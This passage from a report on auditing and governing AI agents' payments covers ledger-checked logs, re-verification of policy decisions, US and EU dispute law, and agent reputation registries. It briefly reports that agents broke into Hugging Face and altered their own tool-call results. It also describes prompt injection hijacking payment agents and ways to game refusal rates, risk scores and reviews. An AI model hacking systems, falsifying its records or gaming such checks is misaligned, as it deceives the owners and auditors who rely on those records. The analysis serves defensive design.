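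The remedy is to compare the log with a record that someone else writes. For a blockchain wallet, that record is the public ledger, which the agent can't edit. An auditor checks that every transaction from the agent's account has an "allow" entry with the same commitment, and that every entry marked "settled" has a transaction on the ledger.

The account's transaction counter helps the auditor check that no transaction is missing from the record. If the counter's next number was 31 at the start of November and 57 at the end, the account sent exactly 26 transactions, and the auditor needs 26 matching entries. But the counter doesn't change when others draw money using something the agent signed. When a seller uses a permit, for example, the tokens leave in the seller's transaction. The auditor therefore also has to check the token contract's records of transfers out of the account, and do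 the same for any contract that holds the owner's funds.

The ledger doesn't show whether a refusal is missing or who used the key. Zhao's worked example, which uses records invented for teaching, has a similar gap. A signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. A person could have used that account, so the auditor can't conclude that the agent sent the fourth. An owner can avoid this doubt by giving the agent an account that nobody else uses.

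Zhao allows three conclusions about a claim such as "every payment in November passed the policy check": supported, contradicted or undecidable. One unauthorised payment contradicts the claim if the log of verdicts is complete. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the auditor's records include every payment. If the log for one afternoon is lost, that afternoon's payments are undecidable, and the auditor should report the loss separately instead of assuming a violation.

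Approvals need an independent record too. In the same example, the agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for it. Zhao counts this as a violation, because the policy required a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. For a payment, the approval should name the recipient and the amount, and the agent shouldn't be the one recording it.

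### How a third party re-verifies a decision

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a system designed for outside checking. To take a risky action, an agent first gets a random ID for it from a central hub. It then collects signed statements from independent services, each of which confirms one fact. Each statement includes the ID and an expiry time. The hub checks the statements, applies fixed rules to the facts in them, and logs the decision with the evidence.

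His examples are a software release and a medical prescription. For a supplier payment, the accounting system might confirm that the invoice matches an order, and the supplier register might confirm that the payment address hasn't changed. Someone who wanted to re-verify the payment a year later would then:

1. Obtain the entry, the signed statements, the rules in force at the time and the public keys of the services.
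2. Recompute the hashes from the entry to the nearest outside anchor.
3. Check the signature on each statement, using the key that was valid on that date.
4. Confirm that each statement carries this action's ID and had not expired when the hub decided.
5. Confirm that no required statement is missing.
6. Apply the rules to the signed facts and compare the answer with the recorded verdict.
7. Recompute the action commitment from the transaction on the ledger and compare it with the one in the entry.

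The first six steps follow Salfeld-Nebgen's design. The seventh is an addition for payments, because a correct decision about a payment of 0.05 ETH doesn't justify a transfer of 5 ETH.

His sample statement gives the ID and records that a program passed its tests, but doesn't include the version that the service tested. A reader has to trust the hub's link between the ID and that version. To avoid this weakness in payments, a statement about an invoice should include the invoice number, payee and amount, or the action commitment itself.

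If the hub alone supplies the decision time, it can also backdate an entry to make an expired statement look current. An anchor proves that the entry existed by the time of anchoring, but not that the hub wrote it at the recorded time.

Salfeld-Nebgen says that re-verification can't establish whether a signed statement was true, because the service may have been wrong or somebody may have stolen its key. It also can't establish whether the facts changed between the check and the action, or whether an agent that satisfied every rule was pursuing something its owner never wanted.

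### Who should keep the log, and for how long

The agent shouldn't keep the only copy of the record. Hua and colleagues cite METR and Redwood Research's investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had altered the results of their own tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed.

A better arrangement is for the enforcement point to write the log and send the owner a copy of each entry. The owner's copy matters most when a wallet provider runs the enforcement point, because without it the owner has to ask for evidence from the company they have a claim against. Hua and colleagues' software sends the user a signed hash after every record. Before each tool call, it also sends a signed announcement of the call and waits until the user's software has stored it. The provider then can't carry out a recorded call and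 later deny it.

The retention period should outlast any likely dispute. Visa's October 2026 rules require agent platforms to keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells chargeback services. That may be enough for a routine card purchase. But the authority to pay can last longer than the purchase, as with the coffee permit, so an owner should keep the record of any signed allowance until someone revokes it and the time for claims has passed.

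A detailed log is also useful to thieves and competitors because it reveals who the owner buys from, at what prices, and how large a payment can be without being reviewed. *Mandato* therefore replaces sensitive details with hashes, and the operator discloses a detail only when someone needs to check it. Amounts and supplier names are easy to guess, so each needs a random salt before hashing, as secret policies do.

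Kodathala's gateway encrypts each row's detailed contents and erases them after a set period, but keeps the row's hashes and decision. The chain can still be verified after the erasure, but nobody can re-run the original check, so the owner has to choose the erasure date with disputes in mind.

Writers disagree about whether to record the agent's reasoning. Erik P would leave it out of receipts. The newsletter TinyFish criticizes card networks' rules for preserving what happened but not the agent's reasoning, which matters when a customer says the agent misread an instruction. Storing the owner's instructions and the documents the agent read seems more useful, because a model's account of its reasons may be inaccurate.

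### When an American owner disputes a payment

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. Under the text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But it isn't unauthorised if the consumer gave that person the "access device" and hadn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. An access device is a card, code or other means of access to the account, according to the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator.

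It is hard for an owner to recover money after an agent's mistake. According to Chargeflow's summary of the official commentary, a consumer who lends a card to a relative or colleague is fully liable for any spending beyond what they agreed, until the bank hears that the permission has ended. An owner who gives an agent a login and a $100 limit may be in the same position if the agent spends $1,000.

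Lawyers disagree about how certain this is. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's client alert, calls the question between customer and bank "largely settled" and treats human and AI agents alike. CBA, the trade association for American retail banks, found it uncertain how existing consumer rules apply to agents' payments. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents in November 2026, and notes that the regulation doesn't specify whether an agent counts as a "person".

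Goodwin's answer seems likely for ordinary mistakes. If a company runs the agent, the consumer gave that company access. If the agent runs on the consumer's own computer, a bank can argue that the consumer started the transfer. Prompt injection is a harder case because the stranger behind the payment never received a login from the consumer. The consumer could argue that the stranger started the transfer, and the bank could reply that the agent did, but this argument remains untested.

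A consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer is normally limited to $50 if they report it within two business days and $500 after that. Chargeflow adds that liability for later transfers becomes unlimited if the consumer doesn't report the problem within 60 days of the bank statement. These limits don't apply to a transfer that the law treats as authorised.

Consumers can also report an "incorrect" transfer as an error, as the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) points out. That might help if the bank sent the wrong amount, but it would probably help less if the bank did exactly what an agent mistakenly requested. According to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), the bank typically has ten business days to reach a preliminary decision and 45 days to reach a final one. An owner therefore needs to be able to export the log quickly.

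Under Regulation Z, the test for a credit card payment is whether the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the cardholder's conduct made it reasonable for others to believe that permission existed. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. Cardholders can still dispute goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears that loss. A legal article on Mondaq raises another difficulty for merchants, which is how to prove authorisation when an agent, not the cardholder, started the payment.

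Visa's position is clearer. According to Chargeflow, Visa's October 2026 rules make cardholders responsible for whatever an agent platform does, but add no separate dispute procedure. Goodwin notes that following card network rules doesn't protect a platform from a customer's claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

State laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code govern business payments and wire transfers. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A company that accepts "our policy engine returned allow" as its bank's security procedure may therefore bear the loss when someone hijacks its agent.

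An owner who sends ether from an account they control has no bank to bring these claims against. But a company that moves money out of a consumer's bank account may have its own Regulation E duties. According to OBA (2022), a bankers' association, CFPB guidance from 2021 applied these duties to payment apps that have their own logins and no agreement with the consumer's bank. Whether that guidance would cover a particular agent wallet is also untested.

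### European rules on the amount and the payee

European law requires something close to an action commitment. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) and its technical standards, a bank must normally authenticate an online payment with two independent factors. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the resulting code works only for that amount and payee. This requirement is called dynamic linking.

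PSD2's requirement that the payer authenticate a specific amount and payee suits an agent that prepares a payment and asks the owner to confirm it. It is awkward for an agent that receives a €200 budget on Monday and chooses a shop and a price on Thursday, because the owner had no final amount or payee to authenticate on Monday. PSD2 has exemptions, including for small payments and trusted payees, but they weren't designed for agents. Visa claims that its passkeys, which link each agent payment to a verified user and an explicit instruction, support compliance with the European rules. Nobody appears to have tested in court how far a signed mandate can replace authentication of the final payment.

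Chargeflow reports that the UK Treasury asked whether rules on consent and liability need to change for AI agents, and had published no response by 16 November 2026. On 11 November the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would let consumers choose whether an agent confirms every contract, some contracts or none. A record of that choice would be useful evidence of consent, but the proposal isn't law, and its article on agents excludes financial services.

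### A passed check is not consent

Under PSD2, if a customer denies authorising a payment, the payment company's record that someone used the payment instrument isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised it. This makes sense for agents too, because a thief who has taken over the owner's login could add an address to the supplier list and then have the agent pay it. The log would show a valid rule, a listed recipient and a correct verdict, even though the owner hadn't consented to the new address or the payment.

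Consent can be doubtful even when nobody has stolen anything. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the traveller set. The traveller has one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck their bags. They can argue that a usable ticket was an obvious, though unwritten, condition. A receipt would settle whether the booking met the written conditions, but not whether other conditions applied.

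Goodwin advises platforms to record what the consumer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions, and warns that a voice prompt or checkbox isn't enough. A wallet could store the exact screen the owner saw and include its hash in the receipt. The record still wouldn't prove that the owner understood the screen, a limit Zhao also accepts.

### Insurance against a broken promise

Hua and colleagues' scheme compensates users from a deposit made by the agent's provider, without anyone having to argue about consent. The provider makes a specific promise, such as "no payment above $500 or to an unlisted merchant". If a record shows that the agent broke the promise, the contract holding the deposit pays the user a fixed amount. The provider registers hashes of this rule and its settings in advance, so it can't quietly change them after a claim.

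Their prototype supports five kinds of promise, each of which needs different evidence:

| Promise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No destructive action without permission | The action and an earlier permission covering it |
| No action outside a set scope | The action's details, the recorded state and any permission changes |
| No payment above a cap or to an unlisted merchant | The merchant and the amount |
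| No data sent to unlisted recipients | The recipients and any permission changes |
| No more than a set number or total amount of actions | All the relevant actions, results and amounts |

To make a claim, the user files a challenge and posts a bond. The provider has three days to send the session's record to an independent verifier, which compares it with the hashes on the blockchain and applies the rule. If the agent broke the promise, the user gets the payout and the bond back. If it kept the promise, the provider gets the bond. The user also wins if the record is missing or altered. Zhao would call such a case undecidable, but insurance can reasonably put the risk on the party that was supposed to keep the record.

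The researchers tested whether the rules could detect violations in recorded runs from three public benchmarks. A run counted as detected if the system found at least one violation in it. "Extra records" means the researchers changed the agent's software to log more information, such as the user's consent, in a structured form.

| Benchmark | Runs with violations | Detected | Detected with extra records |
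|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | Not tested |
| τ³-bench (customer service) | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) |
| ClawsBench (office work) | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) |

The overall figures depend heavily on AgentDojo, where most rules were simple lists of allowed destinations. Excluding AgentDojo, detection was 18.4% without the extra records and 59.2% with them. The total in the last column reuses AgentDojo's original result. Among runs without violations, false alarms occurred in 6.7% without the extra records and 7.4% with them.

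AgentDojo's result is encouraging for payment rules because a recipient and an amount are easy to record, but the evaluation doesn't report payments separately. Language models also supplied the labels for the other two benchmarks. The labels agreed with human reviewers on 27 of 30 sampled runs from τ³-bench and 24 of 30 from ClawsBench, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels.

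The payout is a weaker part of the design. In the paper's example it is 0.1 ETH, backed by a reserve of 1 ETH for all users. A user who lost 5 ETH would get 0.1 ETH, as would a user who lost nothing. The rules allow users to provoke a violation deliberately and collect the payout, on the grounds that an agent should keep its promises even when someone is trying to manipulate it. This would reward people for finding weaknesses, but it could also empty the reserve before someone with a real loss files a claim. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could also provoke violations in its own sessions to take back the money it had deposited.

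The scheme also assumes that the provider installs the recording software correctly and that the agent can't bypass it. The verifier can detect later changes to a record, but it can't check a payment made through an unrecorded shell command. For a wallet, the ledger could partly fill that gap, because a promise could cover every transfer from the agent's account, including any that the agent's software never logged.

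## Permission before the action and reputation after it

An insurance payout helps a user after an agent has broken a promise, but most people would rather know how an unfamiliar agent has treated others before they deal with it. *ERC-8004*, the draft standard for public registries of agents, is meant to make that information available to anyone, and some designers want wallets to use the information in approving or blocking payments.

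### The three registries

The standard defines three contracts, and each blockchain normally has one copy of each.

| Registry | Who writes to it | What it stores | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Anyone can register an agent; its owner or a delegate can update the entry | A number, its owner and a link to a file describing the agent | Who controls the number, and what they claim the agent does |
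| Reputation | Any address except the agent's owner and delegates | A score, two optional tags, and whether the reviewer has withdrawn it | What those addresses reported |
| Validation | The agent's owner or a delegate requests a check, and the validator they name answers | The validator, an answer from 0 to 100, a tag, a hash of the request and the time of the last update | What that validator concluded about one piece of work |

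Most reviews are of agents that offer a service, and the reviewers are supposed to be their customers. In the running example, a supplier that is itself an agent would receive such reviews. The agent making the payment can also have an entry.

An agent's number is a non-fungible token, a unique item on the blockchain that its owner can sell. The file linked to it may list web addresses, a wallet and the agent's skills. *ERC-8004* acknowledges that registration doesn't guarantee that these skills work or are harmless.

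An earlier version of the review rules expected an agent to sign a permission for each customer who might rate it, and limited scores to between 0 and 100. This let the agent withhold permission from a customer likely to complain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contracts now running require no permission and accept almost any number as a score. Without the permission requirement, people can rate an agent they have never used.

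The validation registry is for checking work. One builder in the discussion of *ERC-8004* describes a market for computing in which the client puts the fee in escrow and the worker locks up a deposit. Anyone can dispute the result. It takes about 11 rounds to narrow a dispute over four billion computing steps to a single step. That step settles who was right, and the loser forfeits a deposit. The outcome is evidence of whether the client got what it paid for, which a policy check never provides.

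### What is running so far

The standard was still a draft in May 2026, according to *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026), a proposal for adding privacy to it. Fatonie and colleagues described it as not yet final that summer, and *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on authorising payments between unfamiliar agents, still called it a "proposed standard" in October. People use it anyway, and its identity and reputation registries have been running on Ethereum's main network since 29 January 2026.

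The validation registry is further behind. By 13 May, Xiong and colleagues had found no confirmed validation registry on the main networks of Ethereum, Base or BNB Smart Chain, another network that runs Ethereum-style contracts. A builder whose design needs one should first look for a deployed contract.

They counted 173,473 registered agents on the three chains. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and at least one declared service. Many of the rest were placeholders, so an agent's presence in the registry is weak evidence that it does anything.

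### Two correct verdicts with bad results

Suppose the agent pays a listed supplier 0.05 ETH for this month's shipping data. The payment is under the 0.1 ETH cap, so the policy check correctly returns "allowed", but the supplier sends last year's file. The owner can leave a bad review, which may warn the next buyer but won't bring back the 0.05 ETH.

Another listed supplier, with an excellent and honestly earned reputation, then offers three months of data for 0.12 ETH. The cap blocks the payment. The data would have been good, and buying it month by month costs 0.15 ETH, so the owner pays 0.03 ETH more. Blocking the payment is also correct, because it breaks the rule despite the supplier's reputation. That reputation is a good reason for the owner to approve an exception.

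A verdict can stop a payment but doesn't show whether the purchase was wise or the goods arrived. Reputation can reflect those outcomes, but only afterwards. Fatonie and colleagues call records made after the event useful for choosing whom to deal with and useless for stopping an action. A bad review can prevent the next payment to the same supplier only if somebody reads it in time or a rule at the enforcement point uses it.

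### Publishing a verdict after its use

On 30 July 2026, Fatonie and colleagues added a link between the two kinds of record to their draft. After the guard contract has accepted a verdict and marked it as used, an attestation, meaning a statement published for others to read, should go to the validation registry. It has eight fields:

| Field | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|
| Agent number | Which agent the verdict concerned |
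| Artifact hash | Which exact action it permitted; this is the action commitment |
| Policy root | Which registered rules applied, without revealing them |
| Policy domain | Which operator keeps those rules |
| Nullifier | Which single-use verdict this was |
| Decision | 1, for "allow" |
| Mechanism | How the decision point reached the verdict |
| Expiry | When the verdict would have run out |

The mechanism field tags each verdict in the shared registry with the kind of evidence behind it. The draft distinguishes four ways of reaching a verdict: the agent vouches for itself, an independent party decides, a zero-knowledge proof shows that secret rules were satisfied, or anyone can recompute the answer from public data. Without the tag, according to comments in Ethereum's copy of the code, all four would merge into "a single green checkmark". The tag for this draft is a hash of the words "zk-secret-policy".

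Anyone can write that tag, though, so a careful reader would also check that the guard has marked the nullifier as used and that the action commitment matches the one in the guard's log.

The link doesn't yet fit the registry it is meant for. The draft's code calls a function named `recordVerdict`, which *ERC-8004* doesn't contain. Under that standard, the agent's owner or a delegate has to request a check from a named validator, and only that validator can answer. The draft could instead name the guard as validator, have it answer 100 and put the eight fields in the file attached to the answer. But the owner could then leave out some verdicts by not requesting entries for them.

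### The same record for 50 requests and for 100

Even if every used verdict is published, the record leaves out refusals, because the guard accepts only "allow" verdicts. Compare two agents under the same policy:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 50 | 100 |
| Allowed and used | 50 | 50 |
| Refused | 0 | 50 |
| Attestations published | 50 | 50 |
| Published verdicts that say "allow" | 100% | 100% |
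| Actual refusal rate | 0% | 50% |

A reader who sees only the registry can't tell A from B, even with more data. After 5,000 requests from A and 10,000 from B, the public records would still match.

A refusal rate can be a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove misconduct. Agent B's 50 refusals might come from a serious problem, such as a fault that misplaces decimal points or an attacker using B to find the cap. They might also be harmless, for instance if B's owner set a very low cap and expected frequent refusals.

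Private logs can hold the refusals, but publishing them would reveal more about the secret rules and about what the agent tried to buy. The attestation would also need another field. Fatonie and colleagues require any public record of refusals to include the kind of each refusal, such as denied by a rule or authorised by no rule, and none of the eight existing fields records this.

Agent B could also dilute its record. If it made 900 tiny payments that the policy was certain to allow, its refusal rate would fall from 50% to 5%:

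```
before:   50 refused /   100 requests  =  50%
after:    50 refused / 1,000 requests  =   5%
```

A reader would therefore need counts by size of payment, or at least the number of refusals as well as the rate.

The engine could reveal less by numbering every request and publishing the number with each used verdict. Agent A's attestations would be numbered 1 to 50, while B's would have gaps. The gaps would show that up to 50 requests had not led to a used verdict, but not what those requests were for. Some might have produced verdicts that expired unused. The action number already in the draft wouldn't show these gaps, because the example spending contract raises its count only when an action succeeds. The numbering would depend on an honest operator, since a dishonest one could keep a second, unpublished sequence for requests it expected to refuse.

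The contributor babyblueviper1 has met the same problem with services that judge proposed actions, and argues in the discussion of *ERC-8004* that a record showing only wins is marketing. The contributor proposes that these services sign and publish each judgement before anyone knows the action's result, then add that result, good or bad. The contributor's own service sends its signed judgements to public relays when it issues them, so other people hold copies that it can't withdraw. At the time of the post, it had recorded six wins and six losses. Twelve results are too few to show much about its skill, but publishing the losses makes the record easier to believe.

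For permissions, the equivalent would be to publish a hash of every verdict when the engine issues it. This would stop an operator from hiding a refusal later, but not from leaving it out in the first place.

### A lenient operator and an agent that nobody registered

Suppose a third agent, C, uses an operator whose only rule is "always allow". C asks 100 times and gets 100 attestations. The proofs are valid, and the attestations have the same mechanism tag as a strict operator's verdicts. C now has twice as many clean entries as A.

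The policy domain and policy root do differ, but a reader can't see the rules behind them. The draft doesn't stop an agent's owner from running the lenient domain and having the agent repeatedly send tiny sums between the owner's own accounts. Counting attestations is therefore pointless unless the reader knows who runs each domain and has a reason to trust its rules, such as a report from an auditor who has seen them.

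The agent number can also be misleading if the domain names no identity registry for the guard to check. In one of the draft's tests, the guard accepts a verdict for agent 999,999, a number no registry issued. Fatonie and colleagues warn that an attestation written after such a verdict would add a number to the public record that can't be traced to anyone.

That entry might not stay orphaned. Registries issue numbers in order, so somebody could publish clean entries for the next few numbers and then register them. A domain without a registry could also use a number that already belongs to someone else. The attestation doesn't name the number's chain or registry either, so it can't distinguish agent 42 on Ethereum from agent 42 on Base.

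A registry that followed *ERC-8004* would detect the missing agent, because only an agent's owner or delegate can request a check. The draft's shortcut function lacks this restriction. Fatonie and colleagues advise readers to look up the domain's registry setting before treating the number as an identity. They left the check optional because the chain where a verdict is used may not have an identity registry.

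### Whether a score should affect permission

Readers could use such records only to choose an agent. ERC-8196, the standard for agents' wallets, also requires a check before every action. The wallet must look up the agent's risk score and refuse the action if the score is above a limit in the owner's policy. The standard has moved from draft to Final on Ethereum's standards site, so its text is settled, but this doesn't mean that anyone has shown the design to be safe.

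*ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) defines the score, which runs from 0 (lowest risk) to 100 (highest). A verification company checks up to five things: the agent's token contract, its contract code, its website, its wallet's history and whether its picture is authentic. The overall score is the average of the checks that apply. Only the wallet check covers past conduct, so the score is closer to a technical inspection than to a measure of reputation.

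One argument for the requirement is that a spending policy checks the payment and may miss a problem with the agent. If the agent's wallet is added on Tuesday to a list of addresses linked to theft, a wallet that checks the score can refuse Wednesday's payment, even a small one to an approved supplier. The owner doesn't have to notice the listing or change a rule. Since a good score never overrides the spending limits, a mistaken score can at worst block a legitimate payment or fail to block a bad one that the policy allowed.

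A business dealing with agents it doesn't know may have no say in the policies their owners wrote, but it still has to decide which agents to let in. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* lets the business require, for example, an audit score of at least 80 and an operator who isn't on a sanctions list. The agent proves that it meets both conditions without publishing the score or its identity. This also protects trade secrets, because competitors can use public reviews to work out who uses which agent and how often.

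Evidence can also change the size of a limit. An owner might start a new agent at 0.05 ETH per payment and raise the cap to 0.1 ETH after an audit. *AgentValve* instead bases limits on trust between agents. Each agent extends some capacity to others, and an attacker can't increase the total that honest agents extend to its group by inventing more identities. If that total is 30, it stays 30 whether the group contains three identities or 3,000. This is a much better defence than counting reviews, but it doesn't help if the honest agents trusted the wrong group to begin with.

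A contributor to the discussion of *ERC-8004*, maceip, takes the opposing view that "Reputation should not become permission." In maceip's view, an owner wants to authorise a particular piece of software to act for a particular person within set limits. An agent's name and history can carry over when its model, instructions or owner changes, so a good record may describe software that is no longer running.

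The argument is strongest for higher limits. An attacker who takes over an agent also takes over its reputation, so giving trusted agents larger limits makes them more profitable to hijack. A dishonest agent could also make 50 honest $1 purchases to qualify for a $500 limit and then steal $500. Published verdicts could make this worse, because clean entries from a lenient domain might earn the agent a higher limit at a strict one, and using that limit would produce more clean entries.

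The two sides disagree less about ERC-8196 than they seem to, because its score can only take permission away, and the owner's policy still has to allow the payment. maceip's objection applies much more to systems in which a score replaces the policy or raises a cap automatically. An owner should probably let a bad score block or delay a payment, and treat a good one as a reason to consider raising a limit by hand. A business that admits agents based on an audit score should set its own cap on what each one can do.

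### How the wallet reads the risk score

Both standards have Final status, but they don't fit together perfectly. ERC-8196 calls its limit `minVerificationScore`, although it works as a maximum. A developer who trusted the name could write the comparison backwards and let only the riskiest agents pay. The wallet must also get the score from a function that Cronian and Johnson make optional, so some verification companies may not offer it.

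Averaging can hide the one result that matters. An agent with perfect results on four checks and the worst possible wallet history gets:

```
(0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 5  =  20
```

A score of 20 counts as low risk and passes the example limit of 20 in Ethereum's text of ERC-8196. The text also requires wallets to reject an agent whose wallet check finds malicious activity, whatever the average score. But the lookup function returns only the overall score, and the detailed results go to the holder of the agent's wallet, so the paying contract would need another source to apply that rule.

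An agent can also lower its average, and so appear safer, by giving the company less to examine. If its website scores 10, its wallet 20 and its picture 60, the average is 30 and the wallet blocks the payment. Deleting the picture from the registration file lowers the average to 15, and the agent can pay again. If there are no valid results, the sample code published by Cronian and Johnson returns 0, the safest possible score. A missing score should block the payment, like any other failure to evaluate.

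Scores can also be misread if the direction of the scale is unclear. Verification companies may post their scores to the validation registry, where 0 means failed and 100 means passed. On a risk scale where lower is better, 5 is an excellent score, but it would look like a near-total failure in the registry unless somebody converted it.

### Bought, farmed and outdated scores

Someone can buy an agent's reputation by buying its number, because reviews stay with the number after a sale even if the new owner runs completely different software. A wallet that relies on reviews should therefore ignore those from before the last change of owner. Risk scores have a different weakness, because the agent's side may pay the company that inspects it. An owner who dislikes one company's score of 35 can try another company, so whoever relies on the score should choose which companies' scores to accept.

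Posting fake reviews in bulk costs very little, and even one review can distort an agent's rating. The reputation registry can return a plain average of an agent's scores, and a reviewer can enter a huge positive or negative number. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one score of about −155,000 would bring the average of the most-reviewed agent, which has 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, down to zero. If a wallet refused to work with low-rated agents, a rival could get an agent blocked by posting one such review.

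Limiting scores to between 0 and 100 helps, but an attacker can still add perfect ones:

```
reviews needed = existing reviews × (target − average) / (100 − target)
               = 4 × (90 − 85) / (100 − 90)
               = 2
```

Here, two fake reviews raise the score of an agent with four reviews from 85 to 90. For the median agent that Xiong and colleagues examined, one fake review was enough to reach 90, costing about a quarter of a cent on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum.

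They also found signs that people already do this. More than 98% of reviews on each chain came with no declared evidence of a payment or a task. Using shared sources of funding as the main clue, they flagged many reviewers as probable Sybils, meaning multiple identities controlled by one person or group:

| Chain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents left with no reviews after removing theirs |
|---|---|---|
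| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

Shared funding doesn't prove that accounts are related, since one exchange can send the first coins to many unrelated customers. But the largest groups also reused the same scores and tags as they moved from agent to agent, which looks much more like software than separate customers. The study doesn't show that anybody lost money because of the reviews.

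Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each review to a verifiable payment or task, limiting the influence of each reviewer and funding source, and replacing the average with a median or something similar. These changes would make farming reviews more expensive. But someone who controls both the customer and the agent can meet a payment requirement by paying themselves, losing only the fees.

A score that was correct when issued can become outdated. ERC-8196 calls for a recent verification, but the lookup function returns a number without a date, so the wallet can't check how recent the inspection was or whether the agent has changed models since. The validation registry does store a date, which is one reason to post scores there once it is running. Until then, the wallet needs a dated, signed score from the verification company and a maximum age set by the owner, and it should refuse automatic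 payment when the score exceeds that age. ACTA has a similar gap. Its credentials have an expiry date, but the proposal doesn't specify how to revoke one early, so an agent that fails a new audit might still be able to prove that it passed the old one.
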